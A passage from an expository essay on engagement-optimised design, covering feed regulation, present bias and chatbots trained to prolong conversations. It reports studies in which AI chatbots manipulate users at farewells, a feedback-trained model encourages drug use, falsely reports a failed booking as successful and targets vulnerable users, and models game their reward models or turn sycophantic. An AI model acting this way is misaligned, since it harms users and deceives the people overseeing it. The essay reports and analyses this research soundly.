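In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted that argument. It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including her family life, and YouTube argued that it was a streaming service, not a social network. The jury could find the companies liable even if her harm had other causes, as long as their negligence was a substantial factor in it. The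 case was a test for many similar suits, but its verdict does not bind other juries.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about children's safety, so it is weaker support for the claim that feeds are addictive.

Several states regulate feeds directly. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both define the term by how the feed chooses content, so nobody has to prove that a minor scrolled compulsively. A feed generally counts if it ranks posts using data about the user, but not if it shows posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

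NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes by default. Until the end of 2026, the law as passed covers only users known to be minors. From January 2027 it covers anyone the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, to give companies time to prepare. She proposed the rules in September 2025.

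Virginia's 2025 law instead limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media app by default, though parents can change the limit. NetChoice sued to block that law as well.

### Timing, features or results

The timing of a reward is central to the theory of present bias, but these rules rarely address it. In the example of the late-night viewer, delaying the euro until the next morning would have been enough to send her to bed. TikTok's commitments ended the programme instead of delaying its rewards. The KIDS Act's clause on losing benefits comes closest to addressing timing, because it concerns rewards that depend on returning day after day. The rewards that Article 9 names are for posting and livestreaming, so a scheme that paid minors to watch might be covered only by the article's general ban on encouraging excessive use.

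Most of the new rules target features. Such rules are easy to check, because an inspector can see whether a video starts by itself, but designers can replace one feature with another. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission update parts of Article 17 without a new law, which Sibony and colleagues welcome. Feature rules also cover harmless uses, such as autoplay in a series of lectures.

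A rule about results would fit the aim better, since what matters is whether people use a service more than they want to, but it would need a way to measure that. The DSA avoids this problem by requiring the platform to study the risk, so the Commission can win a case by showing that the study was poor. The Commission secured the withdrawal of TikTok Lite without anyone finding out how the payments affected people's use of the app.

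### Proving that a feature causes compulsive use

The companies' broadest defence is that no new law is needed. Apple, Google, TikTok and others said in the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that existing EU law already covers these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). This is awkward for TikTok, which also denies that its design breaches existing law, though the two claims are compatible.

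ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and says that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

The objection is strong against the word "addiction" but weaker against the idea behind it, because people can use an app more than they want to without having a disorder. Many participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, for example, chose to limit their own use. Researchers can also measure whether readers who cannot put a novel down want such limits.

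But the experiment does not show which feature was responsible. TikTok's feed combines autoplay, endless scrolling and personal recommendations, and heavy users encounter all three more often than light users. Comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of a feature from the tastes of the people who use it most. Causation is even harder to establish in a court trial about one person's life, because nobody can observe how that person's childhood would have gone without Instagram.

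Platforms could measure how autoplay affects viewing by offering an off switch to users at random. Suppose a platform shows half its users a morning prompt to turn autoplay off. In that group 20% do so, compared with 5% of the others, and average viewing among everyone prompted is 3 minutes a day lower. If the prompt has no other effect, the difference comes from the extra 15% who switched, so turning autoplay off reduced their viewing by an average of 3/0.15 = 20 minutes a day. The platform could also count how many users who turned autoplay off in the morning turned it back on that night.

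## Chatbots rewarded for keeping users talking

A feed picks from existing videos, but a chatbot writes each reply for the person reading it, so its developer can shape the replies to make conversations last longer. Developers usually do this with a reward in the machine-learning sense, which is a score that a program gives to a reply. Users don't receive this reward, as they would a voucher or a streak prize. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot or to choose which reply it sends.

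### Turning chat logs into a reward

Chai Research runs an app in which chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made its chatbots more engaging. Because paying people to rate replies is slow and expensive, the researchers labelled replies by what users did next.

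The researchers started with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. In the main version, they labelled a reply 1 if the user went on to send at least K more messages, and 0 otherwise. If K = 2, a conversation with ten chatbot replies has eight labelled 1 and two labelled 0. This assumes that the last two replies put the user off.

They then trained a small language model to predict the label. Given the recent conversation and a possible next reply, this reward model estimated how likely the user was to keep talking. They didn't change the chatbot itself, but whenever a user wrote something, it generated four possible replies and the app sent the one with the highest score.

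A slightly higher chance that each reply keeps the user can make conversations much longer. If each reply has a 90% chance of keeping the user, conversations last ten replies on average. If the chance rises to about 94%, the average rises to 17. This 70% increase matches the largest gain that Irvine and colleagues report.

As in the two-selves model of feeds, the labels don't record why a user stayed. A user who enjoyed the conversation and one who stayed up later than they intended are both labeled 1, so the labels can reflect present bias.

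### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai also tried a label based on a button that lets users reject a reply and ask for another. In a thirty-day test, the researchers gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
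|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users, possibly because a bad reply can also prolong a conversation if the user stays to correct it. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the top two rows is likely but not certain.

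According to the paper's summary, conversations up to 70% longer lead to a retention gain of more than 30%. In this test, though, the 30% gain came with conversations only 17% longer. A company that cares about retention therefore has a commercial reason not to maximise length alone. But retention still measures use, and people also return to things they wish they used less.

Meta has since applied similar ideas to the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state in *CharacterFlywheel* that the goal is to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people use the chatbots, and depth is how much they use them if they do so at all. In week-long tests, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

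Meta's main reward came from annotators who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The company also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used these predictions to choose training examples but not as a direct reward, because it considered them too easy to game. For instance, users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so a chatbot rewarded for thumbs-ups can learn to flatter.

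The twelfth version of the chatbot became better at earning a high score from the reward model without becoming more engaging, so it fell short even by Meta's own standard. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, which was unusually often, yet breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta then set a 65% ceiling on how often a new version's replies should score higher. Its other checks covered things such as tone, refusals and safety, but not whether users wanted to spend the extra time.

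A developer can also have good reasons to predict who will return, since a mental-health chatbot can't help people who stop using it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training one such chatbot, Ash, on predicted retention alongside measures of welfare that limit how it may raise retention. People who use Ash more also improve more on a depression questionnaire, though this may be partly because people who feel better are more willing to continue.

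### Farewells in companion apps

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the chatbot a last chance to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

They then audited six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 responses from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into types, such as telling the user she was leaving too soon or that the chatbot needed her.

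The share of manipulative responses was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. Chai had the lowest share of the other five, although it had published a method for maximising engagement. The audit can't show whether a company designed these responses, whether training produced them, or whether the chatbot was playing a clingy character. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters.

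To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a neutral message or one of the same manipulative messages in an imaginary app, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they would want to stop using the app.

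| Response to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Wish to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but that figure is so high partly because people who got a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. Even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half.

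When a chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, people stayed about four times as long as they did after a neutral goodbye, but the tactic also raised the wish to quit from 46 to 74. Claiming to exist only for the user similarly increased both the time people stayed and their wish to quit. Both tactics would look successful if session length were the only measure.

Even a small effect on quitting would make such tactics reduce the total time users spend on the app. Suppose a typical user would otherwise spend ten minutes a day on the app for another thirty days, or 18,000 seconds. When the chatbot claims to need the user, the app gains 26 seconds. If that claim makes just one user in 500 leave for good, the app loses an average of 36 seconds per user, which is more than it gains. However, the experiment measured intentions about an imaginary app, so it doesn't show how many real users would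 leave.

The hook about "one more thing" held people longest and did not significantly raise their wish to quit, so session length and retention would give a company little reason to drop it.

### Why people stayed

Present bias isn't needed to explain these results, because participants gave up little by staying an extra minute and the study design didn't require them to lose sleep. De Freitas and colleagues measured four emotions that might have kept people talking. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger led people to write more under all five tactics, though not to stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects.

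The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative message. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. Politeness can therefore keep people talking even when they don't want to continue and don't feel tempted to.

In a later experiment, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship. Guilt may have more effect on users who have talked to a companion for months, but these experiments didn't test that.

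Present bias can still add to the effect of curiosity if a tired user stays up to hear more, like the viewer who gave up sleep for videos. A developer could separate the two effects by having the chatbot promise to tell the user more tomorrow, which keeps the curiosity but removes the immediate payoff. A button that ends the conversation before the chatbot can answer would remove the need to be polite.

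A lonely user may spend hours with a chatbot because she has nobody else to talk to. She might choose the same hours in advance, in which case present bias would not explain her use. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that long daily use was associated with worse outcomes, and that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment were more likely to experience negative effects. These are correlations, and distress may lead people to use chatbots more.

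*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. Romantic messages may not cause the extra length, since people who want a long conversation may be more likely to turn it romantic. But a reward model trained to predict long conversations would probably still learn to give romantic replies high scores, because the correlation is enough to improve its predictions.

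### Training on approval

A developer can ask users to rate a reply instead of measuring whether they keep talking. This avoids counting an angry correction as a success, but people also give ratings in the moment, so present bias can affect ratings too.

Suppose an angry user tells a chatbot that she wants to quit her job. Encouragement is worth 4 to her now but leaves her 4 worse off later. Honest advice is worth nothing now and 3 later. If she gives later effects half weight (β = 1/2), encouragement feels worth 4 − 2 = 2 and honest advice 1.5, so she gives encouragement the thumbs-up. By her long-run preferences, encouragement is worth 4 − 4 = 0 and honest advice is worth 3.

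In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list such short-sighted ratings among several reasons user feedback can be a poor guide. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, when the simulated user wanted encouragement.

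In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Users approve only because they can't see the error, so present bias isn't involved.

The most worrying result is that when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and gave only them such replies. An average over all users could easily miss the problem. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The study shows that rewarding a model for user approval can teach it to manipulate people, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings to provoke such behaviour.

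OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

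Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Ratings were probably not the only influence. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the newspaper, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled it when tests showed that users kept coming back. Giving more weight to return visits would not have caught this problem.

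### Tests of newer models

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models against a design code drawn up with advice from psychologists. One rule forbids engagement hooks, meaning tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependence beyond what the user asked for. Other rules cover flattery, claims to have emotions and failing to disclose that the user is talking to an AI.

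The test makes 3,147 checks on replies to 969 opening messages, some written by ChatGPT users and others adapted from real messages. Models from xAI improved most. Grok-3 had the worst result, breaking the rules in 67.3% of checks. Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the best, at 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra broke them in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. More capable models didn't always do better, and giving an earlier Claude model more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

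These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had already led some model to break a rule. Engagement hooks are also hard to judge. When the researchers reworded messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 39% of comparisons, more than for any other rule. A follow-up question can keep someone talking, help them get a better answer, or do both.

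Most of the checks concern the reply to a first message, so they provide little evidence about what happens when someone tries to leave. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental-health support, complained that every chat ended with a series of questions. Another had told the chatbot to stop asking questions, but said it still sent the last message.

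Longer tests may catch more of this. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Every model they could compare broke at least one rule in a larger share of these conversations than of the single messages, partly because it had more chances to. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark published in November, uses a simulated user who becomes increasingly attached to the chatbot. If the chatbot urges caution or suggests talking to real people, the simulated user briefly acknowledges the concern and then presses on, so one good answer is not enough to pass.

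### What companies say, and how they earn

Chai and Meta say in their papers that they optimise social chatbots for engagement. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a different aim: "Our goal isn't to hold your attention". OpenAI says it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

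Another summary of the New York Times investigation, in The Decoder, says that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at ChatGPT. Both accounts can be true, since a company can care a lot about how often users return without caring how long they stay. OpenAI's statement doesn't explain how it distinguishes a useful habit from an unwanted one.

How a company earns its money affects how much it gains from longer conversations. Suppose each reply costs a company 1 cent to generate. If it can show advertisements worth 2 cents with each reply, 100 extra replies a month bring in a profit of $1. If the user pays a flat $20 a month instead, the same replies cost the company $1, and they are worth generating only if they make the user at least 5 percentage points more likely to renew for another month. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, but not the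 incentive to make people feel they can't do without the product.

Advertising can also drive people away. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a service that can add an advertisement to each answer or leave it out in the hope that the user will stay and eventually subscribe. The service does best by showing advertisements only when the immediate income exceeds the long-term value of an answer without them. In their simulations, heavy advertising raises income at first but shrinks the user base later, especially if users can switch to rivals. The model assumes that advertisements put users off, and it leaves out the possibility that a service might prolong conversations to show more of them.

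Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have put advertisements in their AI products, while Anthropic has not. Among the companion apps in the farewell audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest shares of manipulative responses, but Chai had a lower share than Replika and Character.ai, neither of which carried advertisements. The audit compared too few apps to show what difference advertising makes.

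### Laws on companion chatbots

The first American laws on companion chatbots rely mainly on reminders. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to remind users at least every three hours to take a break, but only if they know the user is a minor. Both laws also require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

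An earlier version of the California bill would have regulated engagement more directly, by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A reminder after three hours doesn't address a farewell hook that works within seconds, or a reward model that lengthens a conversation from ten replies to seventeen.

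Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further. They would forbid companies from designing human-like chatbots to replace social contact or make users dependent, and would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companionship services would also have to provide an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or using certain words.

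A chatbot that answers "I'm heading off now" with "one more thing" would break such a rule if the user's message counts as asking to leave. A regulator could check this from outside the company by saying goodbye to each app 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. To enforce a ban on designing for dependence, the regulator would probably also need to see which rewards the company uses in training.

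## Whether users are worse off

A rule that stops a chatbot from prolonging a conversation assumes that the extra minutes do the user no good. Most criticism of streaks, endless feeds and automatic renewal assumes something similar. Set out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. What people choose in the moment often differs from what they would choose in advance.
2. Designers can widen this gap and earn money from it.
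3. When the two choices differ, the one made in advance is the better guide to the person's interests.

If the first and third claims are true, heavy use doesn't show that a product benefits its users. The second claim matters for assigning blame, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even a platform trying only to please people can misread their behaviour.

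Use can be an unreliable sign of benefit even if most users gain a good deal. Determining whether users are worse off overall requires a standard for what is good for them and a way to measure it, and economists disagree about both.

### Which self to ask

The usual standard is the person's long-run preferences. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin add up all the costs and benefits as seen from a moment before the first decision. All of them are still in the future at that point, so β doesn't affect the comparison. By this standard, the viewer who gives up sleep worth 4 for videos worth 3 is worse off by 1.

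One reason to favour the long-run self is that the impatient preference is brief. On any given evening the viewer wants to keep watching, but on every earlier day she would have wanted to stop that evening. Kleinberg and colleagues also call the long-run preferences the "actual" ones, though they acknowledge that one could say a person just has two inconsistent sets of preferences.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious standard in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B only if she would never choose B when both are available, whatever the time or circumstances. If her choices conflict, neither option counts as better, unless independent evidence shows that she misunderstood one of the choices.

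Suppose the viewer has β = 1/2 and would again lose sleep worth 4 by watching another ten minutes of video. If the video is worth less than 2 to her, she would turn it down both in the morning and at night. If it is worth more than 4, she would choose it both times. Between 2 and 4, she would turn it down in the morning but choose it at night, so we can't tell by Bernheim and Rangel's standard whether watching leaves her worse off. With β = 0.75, her choices conflict only between 3 and 4.

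Alice's long-run self and the impatient Alice who washed the car would both reject the outcome, because she put in an effort of 1 and got nothing. She accepted the offer only because she wrongly expected to clean her room afterwards. Someone who gives the long-run self no special authority can therefore still agree that an exploitative reward left her worse off, whereas the case against late-night videos depends on the disputed third premise.

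### Enrichment and temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models a user's choices without referring to separate selves. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants to get from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options include activities outside the platform.

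Suppose enrichment makes up a quarter of the score and temptation the rest.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science video | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Prank clip | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 3 |

If the user's alternative is the other app and the platform recommends only the documentary, she leaves and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the science video, she stays and gets 5. If it then adds the prank clip, she picks the clip and gets 0. In standard theory, an extra option can't make her worse off, because she can ignore it.

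If her alternative is studying, all three videos would draw her away from something better, so the platform should recommend nothing. Whether an hour on an app is a loss therefore depends on what the user would otherwise have done. One of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a fifteen-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

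Anwar and colleagues estimate enrichment from ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. In a simulation based on real film ratings, they made the stronger assumption that temptation doesn't affect ratings at all. Their recommender gave users more enrichment than its rivals did, but that result depends on this stronger assumption, which is plausible when someone rates a film on reflection but less so when an angry user gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for agreeing with her.

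### Effort, money, time and other people

People waste effort when they work toward a reward they never collect. With the unreachable goal of 4.49, their loss is small compared with having no offer, but large compared with having a reachable goal. A defender of the goal could therefore cite the first comparison, and a critic the second.

Gym owners keep the fees that members overpay, and when shops compete, buyers who forget to claim their rebates pay for the discounts of those who remember. Such schemes may not make society poorer, but they move money from people who misjudge their own future behavior to people who don't.

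When a viewer stays up later than she planned, the platform doesn't gain the time she loses, only what advertisers pay for her attention. Regret is poor evidence that users are worse off. By the next morning the pleasure is over and only the tiredness remains, so people may regret even an evening that was worth it. What they would have chosen beforehand is better evidence.

A product can also harm people who don't use it, in which case neither the user's long-run preferences nor their impatient ones will reveal the full harm.

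### A product that users wish nobody had

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of harm among more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They would later draw an amount at random and offer it to a student only if it was at least as much as she had asked for. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because a student who would accept $50 but asked for $80 would miss out on an offer of $60.

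They then changed what would happen to everyone else. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for current users:

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student deactivates alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| Other participants on campus are asked to deactivate too | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participants on campus deactivate | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

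About nine in ten users wanted some payment to deactivate their accounts if other students kept theirs. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred that everyone on campus deactivate, including themselves. Among students who didn't use the platforms, 83% would have paid something for a campus without TikTok and 56% for one without Instagram.

The averages imply that, compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, a user is $24 worse off when everyone uses it and $79 worse off when they are the only one without it. Each user therefore has a good reason to stay, even though the average user would prefer that nobody had it. The researchers call this a product market trap.

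That calculation does not involve present bias, so even a patient student with perfect foresight would keep the app. A time limit on her own phone would help her control an impulse, but it would also make her miss out on more. Among surveyed users who wished the app did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

Only 5% of students would have preferred a world without a maps app, which the researchers included for comparison, while 57% would have preferred one without TikTok and 58% one without Instagram. Among people who used TikTok, however, the figure was 33%, well below the 60% who would have paid for a campus-wide break. People may want a shared month off from an app they would miss if it disappeared. The figures come from students, who may feel more pressure to keep up with their peers than older people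 do.

Closing one platform might not free its users, who may then feel pressure to join whichever app the others move to. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps considerably more if everyone lost TikTok at once than if they alone gave it up.

### What happens to people who leave

In another experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised users' reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and used Facebook less after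 the experiment ended.

A much larger study around the 2020 election found smaller effects. People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.060 standard deviations better than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. Participants knew they had deactivated their accounts, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Leaving social media may also help more during an election campaign than at other times.

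These results seem at odds with the payments people asked for. Half of the people in the first study had wanted $100 or more to give up Facebook for four weeks, yet those who gave it up felt slightly better on average. From the trap study, one would also expect a person who leaves alone to be worse off.

People may overestimate how much they will miss by quitting. After a month off Facebook, participants in the 2020 study asked for less money to stay off for another month, but at most 13% less. Either they had learned little from the break or they still wanted Facebook for reasons other than feeling good, such as getting the news. A person can reasonably accept a slightly worse mood in return for knowing what is going on, even though this would lower their happiness score.

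### The case for trusting users' choices

Free services appear to benefit their users greatly. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers estimated in 2019 that the median American would want $17,530 to go without search engines for a year. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2026), Aral, Benzell and colleagues asked 19,923 American users about four social platforms. The average value users placed on a platform ranged from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. They calculate that each platform gives American consumers benefits worth between $53 billion and $215 billion a year. People who spent more time on a platform also valued it more, as we would expect if use were a sign of benefit.

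These figures are stronger evidence against the argument about present bias than they may seem, because someone who names a price for a month without Facebook is choosing in advance, when no particular post is tempting her. If most of her use were a lapse of self-control, she would accept a low price or even welcome the break.

These amounts are weak evidence against the trap, because Aral and colleagues asked how much people would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. Students valued TikTok at $55 by the same measure. The amounts are also rough. In the second wave of surveys, only one respondent in a hundred had a chance of being held to an answer, and the researchers varied the highest price on the list between $100 and $200 because the range can influence people's answers.

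In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's model in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), even an addict makes the best choice by her own standards. Suppose a month of a game is worth 10 to a player, and the habit it leaves makes each of the next four months worse by 2. She foresees this, plays anyway and ends up 2 ahead. In the third month she may sincerely wish she weren't hooked, although she would make the same choice again. The model also predicts that people with strong addictions will quit abruptly, so sudden departures from an app don't prove that the app exploited anyone's impulses.

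A person like this would never pay for time limits or keep underestimating her future use, but participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment did both. They also foresaw how their habits would change, which doesn't rule out present bias. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers who cut down before an expected price rise could be both forward-looking and time-inconsistent.

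In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden rejects the idea that each of us has an inner, consistently rational self and that economists should serve that self's preferences. Someone who plans an early night and then stays up may regard both the plan and the decision to stay up as her own. Sugden would judge a market by the opportunities it gives people to get what they want, whenever they want it.

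Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that inconsistent choices show that a person is in conflict, but not which side is mistaken. The mistake may be in the plan, since someone who decides at breakfast to skip dinner isn't hungry yet. They add that regulators don't know how biased each person is, or what she already does to control herself. A rule that turns off videos at eleven leaves the viewer better off by 1 for every ten minutes it cuts, but someone who values those ten minutes at 5 and the lost sleep at 4 is worse off by 1.

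Part of the reply is that many users decide for themselves which self to favor. A person who sets a limit in the morning, and pays to keep it, is asking for help against her later choice, and no official has to decide which self is right in order to offer her that tool. This case is awkward for Sugden because the tool adds an option in the morning by removing one at night. And if neither self has special authority, a feed built to appeal to impulses isn't neutral either. These replies support optional limits much better than bans.

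### Exploitation, noxious markets and attention

Philosophers have criticised the same products on grounds that depend less on adding up gains and losses. Allen Wood defined exploiting someone as using them for one's own ends by playing on a weakness or vulnerability. This is wrong when it also shows disrespect, but a lawyer may exploit a gap in an opponent's argument without doing anything wrong.

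An argument in business ethics applies Wood's account to social media companies. They profit from addicted users' cravings with those users' help, because the algorithm learns from each person's behaviour what will keep them there. A cigarette doesn't adapt to the smoker. The companies also insult users by treating their interests as irrelevant, which is arguably worse than a paternalist's belief that they misjudge those interests. Defenders may point to social media's enormous benefits, but companies could offer messages, news and contact with friends without the features that make people use it compulsively.

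The premise that addiction harms people is about welfare, but the standard for harm is what a person is able to do, such as stay healthy, reason and keep up relationships, rather than what she prefers. The charge of disrespect doesn't depend on how large the harm is. Both the premise and the charge concern addiction, which is much narrower than present bias. A 2014 meta-analysis by Cecilia Cheng and Angel Yee-lam Li estimated that about 6% of people were addicted to the internet. The argument therefore needs some adjustment before it applies to someone who scrolls for twenty minutes longer than she planned.

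Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, use a test from the philosopher Debra Satz to judge whether the market does extreme harm to individuals, harms society, relies on people's weakened capacity to choose, or takes advantage of needs they can't walk away from. Doing badly enough on any one of these can make a market noxious, and Castro and Pham find that the attention economy does badly on all four.

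Later research has weakened their evidence of harm to individuals more than their other evidence. The evidence of harm came from correlational studies of teenagers and a few trials, including one in which people who quit Facebook for a week were 55% less likely to feel stressed. The larger deactivation experiments found much weaker effects.

Castro and Pham's last criterion can apply even if no one becomes less happy or less rational. Employers do business on these platforms and friends plan weddings there, so even people who fully understand the risks have to join. The students' payments later gave a monetary measure of something similar. Castro and Pham say that this concern would not apply if the services' real purposes were more obvious and users could opt out of the habit-forming design. They propose warning labels modelled on those for tobacco. A label could make the purposes more obvious,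 but it could not let users opt out of the design.

James Williams (2018) argues in *The Citizen is the Product* that when people attend to one thing, they give up everything they could have attended to instead, such as a parent's talk with an anxious child. He distinguishes three kinds of attention. The "spotlight" lets people do what they want to do, the "starlight" lets them be who they want to be, and the "daylight" lets them reflect on what is worth wanting.

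None of the measures described so far would detect damage to what Williams calls daylight, the ability to define one's own goals. Judging harm by the preferences of a user's long-run self works only if those preferences are worth consulting. If years of short videos leave someone with no wish to read a book, she may report no regret, refuse a time limit and ask for a high price to quit. Williams would still say that she has lost something, because his objection is about autonomy, not satisfaction. That also makes the objection hard to test, and he offers the three lights as a useful way of thinking rather than as a scientific claim. He extends the objection to politics because a democratic government draws its authority from the will of its citizens.

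### When an uncollected reward wrongs someone

Most lottery tickets win nothing, but few people think that this alone wrongs the buyers, who can find out the odds. Offering a reward is therefore not wrong merely because a user fails to collect it.

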